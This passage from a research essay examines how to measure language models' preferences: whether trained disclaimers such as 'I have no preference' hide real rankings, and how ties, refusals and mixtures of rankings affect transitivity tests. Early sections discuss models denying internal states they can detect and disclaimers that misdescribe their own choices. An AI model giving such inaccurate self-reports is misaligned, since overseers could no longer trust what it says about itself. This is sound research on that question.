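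- *The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”* reports finding and removing the mechanism that suppresses such self-reports in some models.

These results strengthen the case that many denials come from a removable habit, but they don't show that the replacement answers are true. Šekrst objects that the direction for claimed consciousness came from comparing answers that affirm consciousness with answers that deny it. Adding that direction makes the model affirm consciousness more often, which shows only that the claim depends on the model's tendency to make it. The deception result has a similar weakness, since a model could describe experiences by imitating the many people who do so in its training data.

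*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) avoids this problem by using Lindsey's method of inserting a concept into the model's activations and asking whether the model notices. Because the concept is known to be there, a "no" is demonstrably wrong. Gemma 3 27B correctly reported an injection 10.8 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Removing the model's refusal direction raised this to 63.8 per cent, so the model had been denying injections that it could often detect. It also raised false alarms to 7.3 per cent of the trials without an injection.

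The same study compared training stages in OLMo 3.1 32B. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions couldn't detect whether an injection had occurred. The ability first appeared after preference optimization, the stage that made denials more common in the smaller OLMo 2. Post-training can therefore make some self-reports more accurate even as it encourages denials, so a report shaped by training can still be informative.

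A comparable test may be possible for preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a "preference vector" in a Gemma model. The researchers added it to the words describing the first of two tasks and subtracted it from those describing the second. Among replies that named a task, the share choosing the first ranged from about 1 to 99 per cent, depending on the strength and sign of the change. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

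Researchers could use this vector to give a model a strong preference for the library and then ask whether it has one. If the model chose the library 99 per cent of the time but still answered "I have no preference", the disclaimer would misdescribe the model's choices. They could then remove the refusal direction and see whether the model reported the preference correctly. They would also need trials without an added preference, because the report would be uninformative if the model claimed a preference every time.

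### Combining the results

The table summarises what each explanation predicts. A model can disclaim preferences whether or not it has any, and the first column of predictions covers only disclaimers that hide a ranking.

| Test | Disclaimer hiding a ranking | Indifference | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one option much better | Neutral answers continue | Neutral answers stop almost at once | Neutral answers stop only after a large change |
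| Reword the question or ask about another assistant | Often produces a choice | Answer stays neutral | Answer stays neutral |
| Allow only A or B, in both orders | Same option nearly every time | No lean towards either option, though perhaps towards a letter | Weak or unstable lean |
| Ask for a random pick | Favours the higher-ranked option | No lean | No consistent lean |
| Attach a small cost to one option | May pay for its favourite | Takes the cheaper option | May not settle on either |
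| Weaken the internal source of denials | Reports the ranking found in forced choices | Still neutral | Still neutral |

Evidence of a hidden ranking would be most convincing if tests with different weaknesses agreed. If a model disclaimed any preference at every budget but chose the library in 97 per cent of forced choices, favoured it when asked to pick at random and gave up something useful to fund it, a trained disclaimer would be by far the best explanation. A result from only one of these tests is much weaker evidence.

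The results remain ambiguous in some cases, such as when a model disclaims preferences at every budget and splits its forced choices evenly when the budgets are equal. The disclaimer is clearly automatic, but it happens to be correct at equal budgets if the model has no preference between the two projects. The forced choices alone can't show whether the model values the projects equally or is undecided.

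A trained principle can also look like a disclaimer. Even if GPT-4o's "No preference" answers about lives in different countries came from a principle of equality, its forced choices would still favour some countries. Whether the principle or the forced choices reflect the model's "real" preference depends on which behaviour the researcher wants to predict, and more tests of this kind would not settle the question.

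## Measuring transitivity when ties and refusals are allowed

Researchers usually test transitivity by having a model compare sets of three options, called triads, in pairs and counting how many triads form strict cycles. A model that is also allowed to answer "equal" will usually produce fewer strict cycles, but it can break transitivity in other ways. Its score can therefore change a lot when the permitted answers change, even if its preferences don't.

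### How coin flips create cycles

Suppose a model has no settled preference on some pairs and, when it has to choose, picks either option at random with equal probability. The chance of a strict cycle depends on which pairs lack a settled preference.

| Settled choices | Pairs left to the coin | Chance of a strict cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 25% |
| A over B | A–C and B–C | 25% |
| A over B, B over C | A–C | 50% |
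| A over B, A over C | B–C | 0% |
| A over C, B over C | A–B | 0% |

If coin flips decide all three pairs among options A, B and C, there are eight equally likely results, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, a flip decides only between A and C, and C wins half the time, which completes a cycle. A cycle is impossible if one option beats both others or loses to both, because every option in a cycle wins once and loses once. A model that always picks the first option listed has the same cycle rates if the researcher asks about each pair once and randomizes which option comes first.

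Now suppose a model has a full ranking but flips a coin for a share u of the pairs, scattered at random. Each answer has a chance e = u/2 of going against the ranking. In a triad ranked A, B, C, a cycle appears if only the A–C answer is reversed, or if only the other two are. The cycle rate is therefore

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

which is 4.75 per cent if the model flips a coin for a tenth of the pairs. The rate is much lower if the unsettled pairs are close neighbours in the ranking, because swapping two neighbours just produces another ranking.

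### The cycle rate in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues drew random triads from the forced choices of 23 models and computed the probability of a cycle. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and the probability fell below 1 per cent for the largest models.

A rate this low rules out those models having chosen mostly at random. If the choice shares are treated as probabilities, a triad of three 50:50 pairs has a 25 per cent chance of a cycle, so such triads can make up at most 4 per cent of all triads.

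A cycle rate below 1 per cent still leaves room for a fair number of ties. If the unsettled pairs, on which the model's choice is a coin flip, were scattered at random, that rate would mean that at most about 2 per cent of pairs were unsettled. But suppose each of the 500 outcomes was unsettled only against the 40 on either side of it in the ranking. Then 15 per cent of all pairs would be unsettled, and the cycle rate for random triads would still be only 0.9 per cent. The low rate is good evidence that the forced choices were transitive, but weak evidence that the models had a settled preference on nearly every pair.

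The procedure for choosing pairs favoured outcomes with similar fitted utilities. The triads may therefore contain more close comparisons than triads drawn from all 500 outcomes, which would make the low rate more impressive.

### What can go wrong when "equal" is an answer

If the model gives a neutral answer for every unsettled pair in the first table, the strict cycles disappear. But a model can still violate transitivity without a cycle if it chooses A over B and B over C, then calls A and C equal. If A and C were tied, anything worse than A would also be worse than C, yet the model prefers B to C.

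Whether a triad breaks transitivity can also depend on what the neutral answer means.

| Answers in the triad | If neutral means "equal" | If neutral means "no ranking" |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | Broken | Broken |
| A over B, B over C, A–C neutral | Broken | Broken |
| A over B, A over C, B–C neutral | Fine | Fine |
| A over C, A–B and B–C neutral | Broken | Fine |
| All three neutral | Fine | Fine |

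Whether a neutral answer means "equal" or "it depends" affects the transitivity result only when exactly two of the three answers are neutral. For example, if a model prefers the larger library grant to the smaller one but answers neutrally when comparing either with the riverbank, its answers break transitivity only if neutral means "equal". When a study combines "equal" and "it depends" into one neutral category, researchers can't tell which standard to apply.

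Adding "equal" as an answer can make an indifferent model look less transitive. Suppose a model values three options equally but answers "equal" only some of the time and otherwise picks at random. The table gives the percentage of triads that violate transitivity if the model answers once per pair.

| How often the model answers neutrally | Strict cycles | All failures, if neutral means "equal" | All failures, if neutral means "no ranking" |
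|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A third of the time | 7 | 52 | 30 |
| Half the time | 3 | 59 | 22 |
| 90 per cent of the time | Under 0.1 | 26 | 1 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If neutral means "equal", the model must give that answer about 90 per cent of the time to do as well as it did under forced choice. Counting only strict cycles would show steady improvement down the table, but counting every failure would show the model getting much worse before improving.

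### Three treatments of the same answers

Suppose a model compares five town projects, A to E, and answers "equal" for A–B, B–C, C–D and A–E. In the other six pairs, it chooses the project with the earlier letter. The five projects form ten triads.

| Treatment of the neutral answers | Usable triads | Triads that break transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1 | 0 |
| Count half a win each and rank by total | 10 | 0, because none can fail |
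| Keep them as "equal" | 10 | 5 |
| Keep them as "no ranking" | 10 | 2 |

Dropping the neutral answers leaves only the triad B, D, E with all three pairs decided. The model's choices on that triad are transitive, but one triad is too small a sample to judge by. If the researcher had forced the model to choose and it had flipped a coin for each of the four neutral pairs, the expected number of strict cycles among the ten triads would have been 1.75.

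The loss of triads is severe in real data too. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values after dropping neutral answers, and those values form 560 triads. The lowest neutrality rate they found on the stated questions was 48.2 per cent. If the model answered once per pair at that rate and its neutral answers were spread randomly across pairs, only about 78 triads would have all three pairs decided. At a neutrality rate of 90 per cent, the expected number is below one.

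Counting half a win each gives A and B 3 points, C 2, D 1.5 and E 0.5. This uses all the answers and produces a sensible ranking, but it can't test transitivity, since any list of totals is transitive. The method also tends to create distinctions that the answers don't support. Here it ranks B above C and C above D, although the model called both pairs equal.

Another method treats options as tied if a chain of choices and ties leads from each one to the other. In the example, all five projects form one group because A–E links the top to the bottom. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) compared the two methods in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*. They asked models which of 40 objects, such as an umbrella or a laptop, would be more useful to a driver in a given situation, so the answers concerned a user's needs, not the model's own preferences.

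With GPT-4, half-points produced an average of 24.5 groups of tied objects and merging connected objects produced about two, compared with an average of 3.56 in the user's stated preferences. Half-points preserved 85 per cent of the user's strict preferences, and merging preserved 14 per cent. But merging did better on a measure that also penalised false distinctions between tied objects. Neither method recovered the user's ties well.

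If the model had refused to compare A and E on grounds of policy, excluding the three triads that contain this pair would leave seven. Two of those break transitivity if the remaining neutral answers mean "equal", so recoding one reply would lower the failure rate from 50 to 29 per cent. A study should therefore report refusals separately from neutral answers, along with the number of triads left.

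### When "equal" does not carry over

The most direct test of whether ties carry over is to find triads with at least two "equal" answers and check whether the third is also "equal". The example has three such triads, and the third answer is not "equal" in any of them. If a model's ties reflected true equality, the third answer would always be "equal". If "equal" answers fell at random on 40 per cent of pairs, all three answers would be "equal" in 18 per cent of such triads. Researchers should compare the observed figure with this kind of baseline.

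The psychologist R. Duncan Luce explained in 1956 why a sensible chooser might fail this test. On Luce's account, a person prefers one option to another only if the difference in value exceeds a threshold δ:

A ≻ B if u(A) > u(B) + δ

Any smaller difference produces a tie. The drinker with the thousand cups of coffee fits this description.

Suppose projects A to E are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, and the model calls two projects equal when their values differ by less than 1.5. It should then call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. The threshold explains the broken triads A, B, C and B, C, D. The other three broken triads all contain A and E, which the model also called equal. The threshold can't explain that answer, because A and E differ by 5.

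Luce's account therefore allows only some failures of transitivity. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, then A and C must be more than two thresholds apart, so the model should never call A and C equal or call a fourth option equal to both.

That last prediction can help distinguish a threshold from indecision. Suppose a model prefers $6,000 to $4,000 and $4,000 to $2,000, but gives a neutral answer when comparing a car with $2,000 and with $6,000. No single threshold fits these answers, but an undecided model could easily give them. The researcher should repeat each question before ruling out a threshold, since one mistaken "equal" could produce the same pattern.

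### Statistical models with ties

A statistical model can also treat a tie as a third possible result, with its own probability. Two standard versions extend the Bradley–Terry model and give each option a positive strength s, the exponential of its Bradley–Terry rating.

Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, adds a tie parameter ν:

P(A wins) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B) + ν√(s(A)s(B))]

P(tie) = ν√(s(A)s(B)) / [s(A) + s(B) + ν√(s(A)s(B))]

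If A has a strength of 4, B has a strength of 1 and ν is 1, the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. A wins 4/7 of the time (57 per cent), B wins 1/7 (14 per cent) and they tie 2/7 (29 per cent). McElfresh and colleagues used the same formula for hesitation, but wrote it with a difference in utility instead of strengths.

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper's version, from 1967, is closer to Luce's idea. It predicts a tie whenever the difference in value on a particular occasion, including random variation, is below a threshold. With a threshold of ln θ, where θ is at least 1, the formulas are

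P(A wins) = s(A) / [s(A) + θs(B)]

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)s(A)s(B) / {[s(A) + θs(B)] × [θs(A) + s(B)]}

When ν is 1 and θ is 2, both versions predict that one third of comparisons between equally strong options will be ties. Their predicted shares differ when one option is stronger, which affects the result if a researcher drops or splits the ties.

| Strengths of 4 and 1 | Davidson, ν = 1 | Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 |
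|---|---|---|
| Stronger option wins | 57% | 67% |
| Weaker option wins | 14% | 11% |
| Tie | 29% | 22% |
| Odds of winning after dropping ties | 4 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Odds of winning after splitting ties | 2.5 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

If Davidson's version is right, dropping ties recovers the true ratio of strengths, while counting each tie as half a win for each option makes the preference look weaker than it is. If the Rao–Kupper version is right, dropping ties exaggerates the preference. A researcher can fit both to the answers and see which better predicts ties in held-out pairs.

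Neither version can represent a case where a model won't rank a car against a wide range of sums of money, because the chance of a tie depends only on the two strengths and one shared parameter. Both versions also fit automatic disclaimers poorly, since those may not depend on the strengths at all.

### Comparisons from models acting as judges

Most evidence on ties and transitivity comes from models that judge which of two texts is better. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, found that judges were less transitive when the prompt let them declare a tie. They note that *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reported the same result.

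This doesn't necessarily mean that the tie option confused the judges, because occasional "equal" answers can double the number of failures even when the underlying opinion stays the same, as the table for the indifferent model shows. Yu and colleagues' measure is also very sensitive to ties. For each question, they link the answers according to the judge's choices, with ties linking both ways, and report the share of answers in a loop that isn't made entirely of ties.

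Yu and colleagues' test set had seven answers per question. If a judge ranked them perfectly but tied the best with the worst, all seven would be in a loop and the score would be 100 per cent, even though only 5 of the 35 triads would break transitivity. The 67.96 per cent they report for Qwen2.5-Max is therefore not comparable with the cycle rate in *Utility Engineering*. Qwen2.5-Max had no tie option, but its figure still includes ties because Yu and colleagues recorded one whenever swapping the two texts changed the judge's choice.

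They also trained a smaller judge on Qwen2.5-Max's decisions after removing those that caused loops. This judge was more transitive than one trained on all the decisions, with an average of 50.50 per cent of answers in loops instead of 64.28 per cent, but its agreement with people was only 0.6 percentage points higher.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, separated two kinds of transitivity failure. In one, A beats B and B beats C, but A either loses to C (a strict cycle) or ties with it. In the other, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C. Most of the failures they found came from ties. Like Yu and colleagues, they recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed with the order of the options.

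They then replaced this rule with one that uses the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge gives text X a 60 per cent chance of winning, 30 of a tie and 10 of losing when X comes first, and 35, 25 and 40 when X comes second. The most likely verdict is a win in the first order and a loss in the second, so the old rule records a tie. The new rule adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives 95 for a win, 55 for a tie and 50 for a loss, so X wins.

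| Judge | Sets of four with a failure, old rule | Sets of four with a failure, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.42% | 8.07% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.26% | 3.79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.23% | 1.94% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% | 2.83% |

Only the rule for combining the models' verdicts had changed. Agreement with the reference verdicts also rose slightly for all four models (from 78.67 to 81.51 per cent for GPT-4o), which suggests that some of the recorded ties were weak preferences hidden by an order effect. This is further reason not to treat every order effect as indifference.

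These rates are for sets of four texts, and each set contains four triads, so GPT-4o's failure rate per triad under the old rule could be from 2.9 to 11.7 per cent. Other studies use a different denominator. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests judges of long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 for Llama 4 and 15.3 for Gemini 2.5. It treats a triad as untestable if option B beats both A and C, since the third comparison can't then complete a cycle. For a judge that chose at random, leaving out these triads would raise the violation rate from 25 to 33 per cent.

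Experiments with people point the opposite way from those with judges. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) cite three studies in which people chose significantly more consistently when they were free not to choose. They also quote Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 remark that intransitivities often occur when someone "forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives".

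The difference may arise because declining to choose between two options doesn't commit a person to calling them equal. Someone can decline to choose between A and B and between B and C, yet prefer A to C, without the incoherence of a judge who calls the first two pairs ties and then picks a winner from the third. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's own experiment, 308 people could avoid or put off any of 75 choices between lotteries at a small expected cost. They rarely did, and mostly when the choice was hard. Everyone had this option, so the experiment doesn't show what effect forcing people to choose would have had.

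Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of transitivity with and without a tie option for a model's own preferences. The judge studies are a poor substitute, because one text can actually be better than another and a judge's mistakes can cause cycles. The data behind *Mind the Gap* could provide a first comparison, since the same models answered questions about the same values in both formats. This would require recomputing the triads with "equal" and "depends" counted separately.

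### One ordering or several

Transitivity is also harder to define when a model is asked the same question repeatedly, because it may choose A over B on some occasions and B over A on others. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten Llama models on 60,000 forced choices between gambles, using two definitions of transitivity for such data. Under the first, if a model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least half the time. Under the second, the model may switch between rankings as long as each one is transitive.

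Clear violations were rare, and only models with chat or instruction training produced them. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model has preferences, because a model that flipped a fair coin for every gamble would satisfy both definitions. So would one that always chose the gamble shown first, since Song and colleagues combined the two orders.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's choices among seven moral principles follow a single order. The weaker test requires them to do so at least half the time, and the stricter test at least 90 per cent of the time. A model that was indifferent between two principles and split its answers evenly would pass the weaker test but fail the stricter one, even though its preferences could be complete and transitive.

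A model that switches between transitive rankings can produce cycles overall. Suppose it ranks A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with the model's separate answers in place of voters.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that something like this happens in practice. They gave seven open-weight models forced choices between 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the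 athlete.

The researchers first tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the answers. Under such a model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The choices broke this rule, called strong stochastic transitivity, more than noise would predict, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed.

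They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, which assumes that the language model uses one of the rankings on each occasion but with some probability ignores it and flips a coin. They summarised the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings are used equally and about 1.4 if one is used 90 per cent of the time. It was at least 1.6 in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and close to 1 in the other nine. The fitting procedure had trouble converging in four of the 19.

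The mixture matched or beat a single ranking at predicting held-back pairs in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is good evidence that one ranking often misses something systematic, but it doesn't show that the model holds several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three rankings for city populations, and Denver came third in two of them and 41st in the most common one, which looks like confusion about Denver.

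Indecision could also produce the pattern. Suppose a model always prefers $6,000 to $3,000 but chooses at random when comparing either sum with a car. Strong stochastic transitivity requires $6,000 to beat the car every time, because it always beats $3,000, and $3,000 beats the car half the time. The model breaks this rule even though its values never change. A mixture of two rankings, one with the car at the top and one with it at the bottom, would fit its answers perfectly.

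The test also assumes that the noise is the same for every option, whereas the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* lets it vary. In the earlier example, the car has a very large variance. If its mean is lowered from 0.5 to −0.5, it ranks below both sums of money. The model then chooses $6,000 over $3,000 almost every time but over the car only 62 per cent of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is only one ranking. Rejecting equal noise therefore doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Uneven noise might also explain why the nine combinations that needed only one ranking still failed the test.

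Chawla and colleagues did not offer the language models a neutral answer, and they discarded replies that named neither item. They also used human ratings of the jokes, but removed the answer "neither funnier". Repeating the experiment with "equal" and "it depends" as options would help show whether the cycles come from indecision or from switching between rankings. If the models mostly gave neutral answers on pairs where the fitted rankings disagree, indecision would be a plausible cause. If they kept picking one item, but not the same one each time, switching would be the better explanation.
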